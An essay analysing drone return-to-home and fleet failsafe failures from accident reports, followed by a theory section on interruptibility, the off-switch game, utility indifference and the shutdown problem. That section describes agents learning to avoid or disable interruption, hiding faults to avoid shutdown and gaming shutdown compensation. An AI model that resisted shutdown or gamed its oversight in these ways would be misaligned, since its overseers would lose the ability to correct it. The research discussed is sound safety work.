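Few drone accidents are investigated as fully as those at Goodwood and Poole. For many of the others, the AAIB publishes only a few sentences, in lists that each cover about two months. The ten lists from October 2024 to May 2026 contain 51 entries, nine of which mention a return-to-home. The entries show how a return can go wrong but not how often it does, and nearly all concern a single drone. When hundreds of machines share the same radio signals, software and airspace, a fallback action that works for one machine alone can bring many down at once.

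### Nine returns in 51 accidents

| Date and place | Reason for the return | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024, St Helena | Pilot's command after a lost signal | No response; the drone was never recovered |
| 10 October 2024, Wiltshire | Lost link | The return did not start; the drone came down about 1,600 m from its launch point |
| 26 November 2024, Surrey | Pilot's command after erratic flight | No response; the pilot guided the drone to a field |
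| 26 November 2024, Isle of Man | Lost link | The drone flew out of sight and did not return |
| 28 November 2024, North Yorkshire | Lost link | The return was "activated but was not successful"; the drone was still missing at the time of the report |
| 29 January 2025, Aylesbury | A wrong setting | The return began as the drone touched down |
| 1 August 2025, near Grimsby | Pilot's command after a loss of control | No response; the drone fell and hit a van |
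| 16 October 2025, Kettering | Low battery | The drone climbed into power lines |
| 1 December 2025, Willington | Low battery | The pilot cancelled the return; the drone later hit a power line |

In five of the nine cases the drone did not respond. In two the return started but failed, in one it started when it should not have, and in one the pilot cancelled it. The North Yorkshire case is hard to classify because the return was "activated" but may never have started. If it didn't start, the drone failed to respond in six cases, and the return started but failed in only one.

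Four of the nine drones had lost a signal or a radio link, which is when an automatic return matters most. A return command cannot reach a drone over a broken link, which would explain why the pilot's command at St Helena had no effect. The AAIB does not say why the drone failed to return by itself or which signal was lost. If it was the satellite signal, the drone may not have been able to find its way home.

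In Surrey the return command failed but the pilot could still steer, so the fault was probably not in the radio link. Near Grimsby the drone responded to neither the sticks nor the return command, which suggests that one fault disabled both. Because the sticks may still work when the return button does nothing, as in Surrey, a pilot should try them at once, as the pilot at Wallsend could have done.

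The Aylesbury drone was a Skylane 250, which takes off vertically and then flies like an aeroplane. Its pilot was landing it by hand after a test flight when, according to AAIB, an incorrectly configured parameter set off an automatic return at touchdown. The drone lifted off again and struck the ground, damaging its wings and fuselage. At Lode almost four months earlier, a low-voltage routine had also begun with a climb just as the pilot landed. In both cases the software started a manoeuvre meant for a drone in flight when the safest action was to stay down. A check on height and descent rate would help, and would have helped in the ArduPilot crash that Taylor and colleagues simulated. But the check needs a reliable height reading, and it must not block a return for a drone that is flying low on purpose.

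### The cancelled return at Willington

It is unclear whether the pilot's decision to cancel the return caused the Willington accident, because the AAIB does not give the time between the cancellation and the collision or the drone's height, position or remaining charge. The collision could have come seconds after the cancellation, while the drone was still near its return path, or several minutes later and elsewhere.

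The other entries suggest that wires were the more general problem. Six of the 51 describe a drone hitting an overhead wire or cable, and five of those six drones were DJI M30Ts. Three of the five hit a wire during or shortly after take-off, with no return involved. In one of these, at Cwmllynfell in Wales in February 2026, the pilot did not know that the mapping software had a layer that displayed cables, according to AAIB (2026). The M30T itself may not be unusually prone to hitting wires, since emergency services use it and often have to fly at night or take off in a hurry.

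Obstacle sensors also have limits. In May 2026 a pilot surveying high-voltage lines in south London relied on a DJI Mini 5's automatic obstacle avoidance, and the drone hit a line. The AAIB notes that the system is not designed to detect power lines.

Cancelling a return can remove a protection that the pilot did not mean to give up. A return normally takes the drone to a preset height, which should be above nearby wires. After cancelling, the pilot has to judge the height alone. A better override might cancel the trip home but hold the drone at a safe height until the pilot deliberately descends. This would not have helped at Kettering, where the drone hit the wires as it climbed. There, the drone would have needed a map of the lines, or the pilot would have needed a warning before the climb began.

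### What the lists cannot show

None of the nine returns ended well, but that follows from how drones get onto the list. Let *p* be the share of all returns that fail, *a* the chance that a failed return appears in an AAIB list, and *b* the chance that a successful one does. The share of listed returns that failed is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

A pilot whose drone flies home and lands has nothing to report, so *b* is close to zero and the result is close to 100%, however small *p* is. Leaving out the cancelled return, there were eight failures, which would be a rate of 1% if there were 800 returns and 0.01% if there were 80,000. The AAIB does not publish the number of returns, or even of flights, so the lists are not enough to calculate the rate.

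The list for August and September 2025 includes successful returns only as details in reports of failures. The report of a drone that crashed in Berkshire on its second flight mentions that it had returned normally from its first. The report of 16 drones that fell during a light-show test in London mentions that ten others returned to their start point.

The records also leave out failures. When a DJI M30 stopped responding near Gainsborough in April 2025 and ended up on the roof of a house, the AAIB did not say whether a return had started. The M30 is closely related to the drones that began automatic returns at Kettering and Willington. The entry is so short that the omission could mean that the return failed, that it never triggered or that nobody asked about it. The lists also exclude accidents that the AAIB investigated more fully, so they are not a complete record even of the failures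 it knew about.

The accounts come mostly from the pilots, who can report only what they perceived. When a pilot reports that a drone "did not respond", it may have received the command and ignored it, never received it, or been in a flight mode in which the return button does nothing. Flight logs could often show which of these happened, and therefore whether the remedy is better software, a better radio or more training.

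DroneXL (2026) criticises the AAIB for relying on such an account after a police drone struck a cable at Sheerness in Kent in August 2025 and injured a child. The AAIB told reporters that a full investigation was unlikely to produce new safety findings. That is a fair reason not to investigate fully when a drone hits a cable nobody noticed, but a weaker one when a drone fails to start its return, because an unexplained software fault may be present in every other drone of the same model.

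Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Returns feature in six of the 18 entries in the first two lists but only three of the 33 in the other eight. If the nine cases were spread randomly, the first two lists would contain six or more of them about 4% of the time. But anyone who picks a dividing line after seeing the data can usually find a striking split. The drop could mean that returns have become more reliable, or it could reflect the weather, the number of flights or the way pilots describe accidents.

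### Docklands: 500 drones and two pilots

On 14 July 2023, 427 of the 500 drones in a light show at Docklands in Melbourne ended up in the harbour. Nobody was hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) traces the losses to wind, which reached more than twice the drones' 8 m/s limit.

Each drone followed its own timed route, at times only about 1.5 metres from its neighbours. The drones had no sensors for avoiding each other and relied on every drone being in the right place at the right time.

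| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot starts the show, and a ten-second countdown begins |
| About 18:30:40 | 45 drones show errors for being out of position |
| About 18:31:10 | Another 78 drones have shown the same error |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically starts moving out over the harbour |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot tries to make the swarm hover but has not selected any drones, so the command fails |
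| 18:31:48 | A second hover command reaches every connected drone |
| 18:31:55 | The pilot notices a drone flying away, and the copilot is told to cut its motors; more than 400 drones now show errors |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The fallbacks did run. When the drones lost contact, many were hovering as commanded, some were trying to return, and others were landing where they were. Each of these actions can be sensible for one drone, but these drones could not hold their position in that wind, and landing in place put them in water, where they did not float. A drone that crossed the geofence was programmed to return, and to shut off its motors if it could not get back inside.

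The pilot could also have ordered all 500 drones to return, but the ATSB notes that this would probably have caused many collisions. The routes in a planned show keep the drones apart on the way out and back, but an emergency return starts from wherever each drone is, so their paths can cross. Five hundred drones form almost 125,000 pairs, any of which might collide. If some drones hover while others fly home through the same space, the hovering drones are also obstacles.

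Once the swarm was over the harbour in that wind, the crew had no good command left to give. The best time to stop was before 18:31:11, while the drones were still stacked above the launch site. By then about a quarter of them had shown position errors, but the software's rules dealt with each drone separately. Under those rules, the pilot was to monitor a drone with a position error and intervene only if it kept moving farther from its target. That is reasonable when one drone has drifted by a metre, but when a quarter of a fleet drifts within a minute, the cause is probably something that affects all of them.

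A fleet-wide rule could have kept the swarm over the launch site if more than, say, 5% of the drones were out of position. The 45 errors at about 18:30:40 would have exceeded that threshold half a minute before the move began. The crew would still have had to land 500 drones in a strong wind, but over a site they controlled rather than over water.

A wind alarm might have halted the launch. The ground station calculated the wind from the drones' tilt and motor speed and displayed it in a corner of the screen, but gave no alert when the wind passed the limit. The pilot did not know about the display, which a software update had added a few months earlier, and the operator had no procedure for checking that pilots knew about new functions. The pilot told investigators that the show would probably have been stopped if they had seen the figure. Before take-off, the pilot had measured the wind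 only at ground level and had remarked that nobody had tested for gusts at the height of the show.

### Too few people for the number of failures

After ordering the hover, the pilot tried to bring back the drones with the worst errors one at a time. The mass loss of contact began 35 seconds after 18:31:55. If the pilot and copilot could each assess and command one drone every five seconds, they would have had time for 14 of the more than 400 drones with errors.

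The company's manual required two flight crew for a show of up to 500 drones. It also required one ground worker for every 100 drones, but the ground workers set up the drones and watched for intruders, and could not take over the flying. Adding pilots would not have solved the problem either, because even 20 people working at the same rate would have reached only 140 drones in 35 seconds, and they would have needed to agree on who would handle which drones.

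A crew this small has to give commands to groups of drones. One such command, the hover at 18:31:43, failed because the software required the pilot to choose the drones first. The mistake caused only a five-second delay and probably made little difference, but a pilot under pressure could take longer to notice it. An emergency hover should apply to the whole fleet unless the pilot limits it to certain drones.

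The operator responded by requiring two regulator-approved pilots at every show, testing the wind with individual drones beforehand and adding several points during the launch where the crew must decide whether to continue. These decision points reverse the default at Docklands, where the swarm moved out over the harbour unless somebody stopped it. A launch that pauses until somebody approves the next stage is safer when the crew is overloaded, provided the drones can hover safely while they wait. The ATSB also recommended that the manufacturer add an active wind alert, which the manufacturer said was technically possible and under consideration.

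### One trigger for many machines

A fault in something the whole fleet shares can trigger the same fallback in many drones within seconds. This appears to have happened at Vivid Sydney, a light festival, on 25 May 2026. Cove reports in *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* that 89 of the show's 1,000 drones crashed, six of them onto boardwalks and a bridge. Nobody was injured. The operator, Skymagic, said some drones had begun "failsafe landing procedures in response to compromised positional accuracy" (LBC, 2026). Other reports attributed the crashes to radio interference.

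These explanations are provisional. The ATSB opened a short investigation, which it expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026, and classed the accident as involving both a collision with terrain and the drones' data link (ATSB, 2026).

DroneXL (2026) argues that the failsafe worked as designed and that the problem was whatever triggered it in so many drones at once. The first claim is persuasive for a single drone, because a drone that no longer has an accurate position cannot safely fly home through a crowd of others, and coming straight down is probably its best option. But this holds only if nobody is underneath. If six drones came down on public walkways, either they had drifted or the area below them was not as empty as the fallback required, so the failsafe could have worked as programmed and still been the wrong design for that site.

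Testing drones one at a time would not reveal this kind of risk. Suppose each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making an emergency landing during a show. If the causes are independent, a show with 1,000 drones will have one such landing on average, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. Now suppose the only cause is a radio fault that occurs in one show out of 1,000 and affects every drone. The chance for each drone and the average per show stay the same, but all 1,000 drones land in the show with the fault and none do in the other 999.

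A smaller accident happened in London on 23 March 2026, two months before the one in Sydney. Skymagic drones were rehearsing over the Thames near the London Eye when several switched to a less accurate way of working out their position. Two came down out of control, and five more later collided and fell into the river. AAIB (2026) reports the operator's finding that something may have partly blocked the antenna of a base station on the ground. The drones shared this station, which sends corrections that reduce satellite position errors from metres to centimetres. The operator raised the antenna and added checks on its signal. The Sydney accident also involved poor position data, but that alone does not show that the two had the same cause.

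The base station makes close formation flying possible, but it is also a single point of failure for the fleet. Suppose a show with 1,000 drones used ten base stations, each serving a group of 100 and failing in one show out of 1,000. One blocked antenna would then affect 100 drones instead of 1,000. But some group would lose its corrections in about one show in 100, ten times as often as with a single station of the same reliability, so the average number of affected drones would stay the same. The groups would also need separate airspace so that a drifting group did not run into the others, and a strong wind would still affect every group.

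### When repeating a command causes collisions

A shared radio problem can also put a fleet's drones out of sync. In a test with 700 Skymagic drones at the Royal Hospital Chelsea in London in August 2025, 17 drones missed the command to start the show. The crew resent it, so those 17 started late. Sixteen drones then collided and fell into the safety zone, and ten returned to the start point, according to the AAIB.

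Repeating a stop command is usually harmless, so the ground station at Mount Disappointment should have kept sending its abort. A start command for a synchronised show is different because its effect depends on when it arrives. A drone that starts two seconds late and flies at 3 m/s is 6 metres behind its place, four times the minimum separation at Docklands. It would have been safer to leave the 17 on the ground, or to halt the others and start again.

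The operator planned to use a larger antenna and an automatic start timer. With a timer, a drone does not need to receive a radio message at the right moment, so a weak signal cannot make it start late. But the drone will also start unless it receives a command not to. If a weak signal blocks a last-minute cancellation for some drones, they will take off while the rest stay behind. A timer should therefore launch a drone only if that drone has recently received confirmation that the show is still on.

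### Delivery drones and warehouse robots

Delivery drones usually fly far enough apart that they don't compete for space, but they share software, weather and routes. Both midair shutdowns of Amazon MK30s in December 2024 followed the same software update, and no fallback could take effect.

In October 2025 two more MK30s, flying one behind the other, hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The second drone flew into the crane even though the first collision had revealed the obstacle. One machine's failure can trigger an interruption for the rest of the fleet, by holding new launches and rerouting drones already in the air. Ordering them all to land immediately would be riskier because it would cause many unplanned landings.

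Amazon's fallback did run the following month in Waco, Texas. A drone's propeller caught an internet cable as it left a customer's yard, and Amazon said the drone then landed safely as designed.

The robots in a warehouse fleet can all stop at once without falling, but they work so close together that a fault in one can spread. The British online grocer Ocado uses robots that run on rails across the top of a grid of storage stacks. In February 2019, an electrical fault at a charging point in its Andover warehouse set fire to a robot's plastic lid, and the fire destroyed the building. A fire at its Erith warehouse in July 2021, which Ocado attributed to a collision between three robots, did far less damage.

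Stopping the robots is the obvious fallback in such a fire, because it prevents more collisions and lets firefighters approach. But it also leaves a burning robot on top of the stacks, surrounded by other battery-powered robots. Driving the burning robot away could carry the fire across the grid. A better plan might stop the burning robot and clear the ones around it, but the control system would have to detect which robot is on fire and rely on its neighbours still working. These fires provide evidence about how a single fault spreads through a fleet, but little about how reliably warehouse robots obey a stop command. The main protections against them lie outside the robots, in fire detection, sprinklers and materials that don't burn easily.

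### Finding room for a thousand landings

Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), write that an aircraft making an emergency landing has to understand its surroundings, choose the least risky site and reach it safely. They argue that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and give much less attention to what an aircraft does after one.

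In a fleet, where each drone can land depends on where the others land. If 50 delivery drones lose their link in the same storm and each picks the nearest empty car park, it will be occupied by the time most of them arrive. Giving each drone a landing place and a turn in advance is more robust than having them reserve spaces by radio, because the plan still works if the radio has failed.

Taking turns uses up battery. If *n* drones share *m* landing places and each place can accept a new drone every *s* seconds, the last drone lands after about

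*T* = *ns* / *m*.

If 1,000 drones share one landing place and land two seconds apart, the last one waits about 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. The drones at Docklands could hover for 26 minutes at most on a full battery. With ten landing places, the wait falls to 200 seconds. A fleet's low-battery trigger therefore has to allow time for queuing as well as for flying home, because a threshold that is ample for one drone could leave the last hundred without power.

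Queuing also requires the drones to hold their positions, so it would not have worked in the wind at Docklands or for drones with poor position data in Sydney. The only fallback in those conditions is to come down immediately, and people's safety then depends on the ground or water below being clear. At Docklands, the operator had set an exclusion zone based on the drones' height and top speed, and boats kept other vessels out of it. Clearing the area below is feasible for a ten-minute light show but not for a delivery company whose drones fly over streets all day, so the company has much more reason to make sure that its drones never all need to land at the same moment.

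## Theory: when a learning agent gains by avoiding interruption

Wrong settings, bad sensors, software errors and lost links explain many of the failed returns described so far. None of those drones had anything to gain by flying on, because a fixed return-home rule does not depend on the value of finishing the search.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, can give a machine an incentive to finish its task. The warehouse robot, for example, received no reward for trips cut short by rain. If a drone is rewarded only for completed searches, training will likewise favour behaviour that makes interruptions rarer.

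The same drone may have good reason to accept a low-battery return. Suppose its current search will earn a reward of 10 and all its later searches together will earn 50. If it ignores a low-battery warning, it will finish the search but has a 30% chance of crashing on the way home and losing the later ones. Flying on is worth 10 + 0.7 × 50 = 45 and returning is worth 50, so the drone returns. If the battery is full and the operator recalls it because of a noise complaint, which doesn't affect its reward, flying on is worth 60 and returning is still worth 50. A drone trained this way could return on every low battery and resist every recall, so its low-battery returns would be poor evidence that it obeys people.

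### How an interruption changes what an agent learns

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption as a temporary change of policy. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. During an interruption, another policy, here "return home", replaces the agent's own. The chance that the agent takes a particular action is then

*P*(action) = *θI* × *P*(action under "return home") + (1 − *θI*) × *P*(action under its own policy),

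where *I* is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption and *θ* is the chance that the agent complies when it does. Orseau and Armstrong make the switch part of the agent instead of part of the world it learns about. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

Whether an agent meets this definition can depend on one line of its learning algorithm. Suppose a drone gets a reward of 10 for completing a short route and 7 for completing a detour. On half of its flights along the short route, an operator turns it back at the midpoint and it gets no reward. The operator never interrupts it on the detour.

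Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the value of each action from experience. After each step, both update the estimate as follows:

new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (reward + value of the next action),

where *α* sets how fast the agent learns. (This leaves out discounting, which makes later rewards count for less.) Sarsa uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes, and Q-learning uses the value of the best action available.

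Suppose the drone already values continuing from the midpoint at 10 and turning back at 0. Its estimate for the short route is 8, *α* is 0.1, and the operator turns it back.

| | Sarsa | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Next action used in the update | Turn back, worth 0 | Continue, worth 10 |
| Estimate after this flight | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Estimate after many flights | 5 | 10 |
| Route the drone learns to prefer | Detour | Short route |

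Sarsa has learned to avoid the place where people interrupt it. It would do so whenever people made the drone turn back in more than 30% of flights, because the average reward for the short route would then be less than 7. A variant called Safe-Sarsa removes this effect with a small change to the update, which uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy even when an interruption has made the drone do something else. The drone's own policy at the midpoint is to continue, so the estimate for the short route rises to 10.

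Q-learning keeps the drone from avoiding interruption by making it overestimate the reward from the short route. That route yields a reward of only 5 on average, so a drone that keeps choosing it gets 2 less per flight than one that takes the detour. Orseau and Armstrong accept this loss because they assume that the reward already describes the task correctly and that interruptions are not part of the task.

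This assumption doesn't always hold. If the operator turns the drone back because the short route crosses a playground, the operator wants it to take the detour. An agent that learns nothing from interruptions can't learn this, so someone has to change its reward instead.

### The conditions on the result

The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every situation. Interruptions can prevent the agent from trying every action. If the operator turned the drone back at the midpoint every time, the drone would never learn that continuing gives a reward of 10.

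Orseau and Armstrong therefore have the agent ignore some interruptions while it is learning, and fewer as time goes on. In one of their schedules, the share it ignores after *t* steps is *c* / log *t*, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* set to 1, the agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, and would need about 10⁴³ steps to reach 1%. Another schedule counts visits to each situation and reaches 1% after 10,000 visits. With a smaller constant, the agent ignores fewer interruptions but learns more slowly.

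A learning agent can be made interruptible by letting it ignore some stop commands at first and slowly raising the probability that it obeys. An emergency stop could not work this way under ISO 13850, which requires the stop to be effective at all times. One solution is to train the agent in simulation and then stop it from learning, since an agent that has finished learning can obey every command. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) points out that slow schedules allow for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step. Faster schedules may be enough in practice.

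The result also depends on what the training record contains. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) showed this in an early test of two learning algorithms. An agent had to cross a small grid representing a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing a point at each step. Its route went through a narrow corridor where it had a 50% chance of being stopped until the end of the episode, which could last 100 steps. It could disable the interruption by taking a longer path and stepping on a button.

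After a million training steps, A2C, which learns from the actions it actually takes, had learned to press the button, while Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, had not. Rainbow behaved this way only after the researchers made it learn from the action the interruption had forced on it rather than the one it had chosen. They had also left out a standard feature of Rainbow that would have made it learn partly like Sarsa.

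In the drone example, suppose the operator turns the drone back, but the training record lists the action as "continue" with reward 0. Q-learning will then value continuing at 5 and take the detour, just as Sarsa does. An autopilot that can override a learned controller therefore has to report to the learning software which action the drone took.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an idealised planner that can learn any deterministic computable environment. No real computer can run this planner, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must learn to resist interruption. They leave open whether the result extends to methods that adjust a policy directly, which are now commonly used to train language-model agents.

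Safe interruptibility can also break down when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam stops braking even though his brake still works.

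In this example, Bob's car learns from interruptions to another car, a case the single-agent definition doesn't cover. The researchers show that if agents can detect interruptions, removing the affected experiences from their training data solves the problem. A delivery fleet might need this filtering if its drones learned separately but shared airspace.

A low-battery return is different from these interruptions because the drone can predict it. Suppose a headwind on the short route drains the battery and forces the drone back on half of its flights. A drone that values the route at 10 will keep setting out on trips it can't finish. Sarsa's estimate of 5 is the useful one here, because the operator wants the drone to plan around its battery.

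Orseau and Armstrong leave this kind of case for future work. They say an agent facing a scheduled interruption should prepare for it as well as not resist it, and that this may require a completely different solution. One possibility is to label each interruption by its cause. The drone could then learn from battery returns as facts about the world, but leave recalls by people out of its learning updates.

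### An agent that is unsure what people want

Safe interruptibility keeps an agent from learning that interruptions reduce its reward. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask instead when an agent that understands its off switch has a reason to leave it working. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure whether an action it is considering would be good for her. It can bypass the switch and act at once, turn itself off, or propose the action and let her decide.

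Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows which case applies, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she allows the good action with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

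0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4. A person who chose at random would have an *e* of 0.5, and deferring to her would be worth only 1. The robot has a reason to keep the switch because her decision gives it information about the action. It would have no such reason if lightning switched it off.

The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it becomes more certain that the action is good. If it assigns probability *p* to the action being good, and *p* is at least one half, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*). Deferring is better only when *e*, the person's error rate, is less than 1 − *p*, the probability that acting is a mistake.

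| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Value of deferring to someone who errs 5% of the time | Deferring pays if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | Never |

A robot that is completely certain of what a person wants gains nothing from letting her switch it off, and loses something whenever she might err. Sometimes it should override her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain will also override a competent adult.

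The example simplifies by using a fixed error rate, whereas in the researchers' own model people err less often when more is at stake. Someone who chooses wrongly 12% of the time with 10 points at stake would do so 45% of the time with 1 point at stake. Because mistakes are more common when little is at stake, the robot loses less from them, which makes deferring more attractive.

Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because it would then choose actions badly. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

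An important objection is that the game assumes the robot already wants what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an agent is a difficult open problem. A drone rewarded only for finding missing people doesn't fit the model, no matter how uncertain it is about where they are.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raised a related worry before the game was published. If programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them, it might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and study the question carefully. But uncertainty makes an agent correctable only about the things it is uncertain about, and this agent is uncertain about the details of a flawed goal, not about whether the goal is right. It would therefore still resist being switched off.

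Another limitation is that the robot in the game can learn what the person wants only from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that deference therefore depends on both where an agent can get its information and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The game also gives the person knowledge that real operators may lack. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly assumes that the human knows the action's value and the robot does not. At Poole, by contrast, the drone's software had calculated that half its total charge was gone, while the pilot saw a battery at 97%.

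The game suggests that a drone should treat battery warnings and people's commands quite differently. A low-battery trigger carries no information about what people want. It may indicate whether the drone can get home, but a drone with its own good estimates of charge and wind would learn little from a trigger fixed at 20%, and would have no reason to obey it when the two disagreed. A pilot's command is more informative because the pilot may know about a child below or a change of plan. DJI and Skydio drones roughly reverse this priority, since the pilot can cancel an early return but usually not the final low-battery landing. Those designs make sense for pilots who misjudge their batteries, which the game doesn't model.

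### Paying an agent to accept shutdown

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it or turn it off, and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair its safety measures or report that they are broken, and make sure that any new agents it creates are corrigible too. The kill switch at Goodwood would have failed the reporting requirement, because the crew had no way to learn in flight that it had stopped working. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes interruptibility as one part of the larger problem of corrigibility.

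Soares and colleagues study a simple case of corrigibility, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and ensure that any agents it builds also obey the button. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

One approach is to reward the agent for shutting down, but if the reward is worth more or less than continuing the task, the agent has a reason to influence whether it is shut down. Suppose a search is worth 10 to a drone, shutting down is worth 3, and the operator has a 50% chance of pressing the shutdown button. The drone can expect 6.5. If it could reduce the chance of a press to 10%, perhaps by hiding a fault, it could expect 9.3, so it would give up as much as 2.8 to do so. If shutting down were worth 15 instead, raising the chance of a press from 50% to 90% would gain it 2, so it might behave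 alarmingly to get the operator to shut it down.

A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the value of the search changes. If the drone sees someone waving, finishing the search becomes worth more than shutting down. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed making an AI indifferent to an event such as shutdown. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's compensation for being shut down always equals what it could expect to earn if nobody pressed the button.

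This agent shuts down when told to, and it won't sacrifice anything just to change the chance that the button is pressed. It also won't sacrifice anything to keep the button working in the machines it controls. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software for heavy construction machinery. If making the machinery obey the stop button took any effort, the agent would leave that feature out. People could then shut down the agent while its machinery kept running.

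The compensation also gives the agent a strange incentive to avoid bad news. Suppose the agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it can expect 5. It could build a device that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent earns 10, so its compensation for being shut down would also rise to 10.

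A drone could do the same with its battery if its designers treated a low-battery return as a shutdown and compensated it in this way. It could waste charge whenever a search was going badly, so that only successful searches ran to the end, which would raise the compensation for the searches it cut short. The operator would see a drone that always came home when its battery was low, but unusually often from difficult searches. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the compensation might solve the coin problem, but they find the machinery problem harder.

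They don't favor penalties for tampering either, because an agent that gains by deceiving its programmers still has a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather build an agent that never has that reason.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) supports their doubts about combining everything into one score. It presents a proof that no single reward can meet all five of their requirements across a broad class of problems. It instead proposes separate rewards in a strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. An autopilot similarly ranks failsafes above the mission, and both approaches risk applying a fixed order that is wrong in an unusual situation. *Corrigibility Transformation* reports a method that works for any goal and meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for agents that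 an agent creates.

Even if an agent had a perfect incentive to shut down, its designer would still have to decide what shutting down means. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should stop its machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or spend days taking the building apart. Drone designers make a similar choice on a smaller scale when they decide whether a drone should land, return home or cut its motors.

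### When useful agents care about being switched off

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) tries to identify which features of an agent make it interfere with its shutdown button. He sets out conditions on the agent's preferences rather than assuming that it maximises a single score. For example, if it prefers outcome A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C. He proves that an agent meeting six such conditions will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers to be shut down.

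An agent could avoid this by having no preference about the button, but Thornley shows that such indifference is hard to combine with being useful. Consider an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run. It prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Six short outcomes and six long ones make 36 pairs. If the agent is indifferent between finding three facts in a short run and two in a long one, it must prefer four in a short run to two in a long one. Each long outcome can therefore match at most one short outcome, so the agent can be indifferent in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it cares which run it gets, and therefore whether someone presses the button.

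Patience makes the problem worse. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Thornley shows that, under some further assumptions, it would also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding tomorrow's 101. A less patient agent would give up less to prevent the shutdown, but it would also be worse at long tasks.

The more a drone values its later searches, the more reason it has to protect its battery by returning home when the charge is low, but the more it has to lose from a permanent shutdown. In the earlier example, the drone went home on a low battery because its later searches were worth 50. If it valued them at only 20, flying on would be worth 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 24 and returning would be worth 20, so it would ignore the warning.

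In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Thornley's model leaves out the request to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something nasty than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent can likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. The request is also evidence that something has gone wrong, which gives an agent that cares about the consequences a reason to stop.

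Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering with the button. He doubts that anyone could check whether an agent had learned a general aversion or only an aversion to the tricks used in training. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent from taking an unusually good opportunity to tamper. Thorstad replies that special training is needed only if the agent would otherwise ignore people's requests, and that Thornley has not shown that it would.

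Thorstad's objection is strongest in the cases that concern him, where continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe and people say so emphatically. It is weaker for everyday interruptions. An operator who recalls a search drone because of a noise complaint gives it little evidence that finishing the search would do serious harm. A drone whose goals include satisfying people's wishes would still return, but one trained only to find missing people might not.

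Thorstad also questions the more general argument that self-preservation helps with almost any goal. An agent may have several goals, and some of them, such as respecting people's preferences, may favour stopping. This is a good reason not to assume that every capable agent will resist. It doesn't help a designer whose reward function leaves those other goals out. (He finds the existing shutdown tests on language models too limited to settle the question.)

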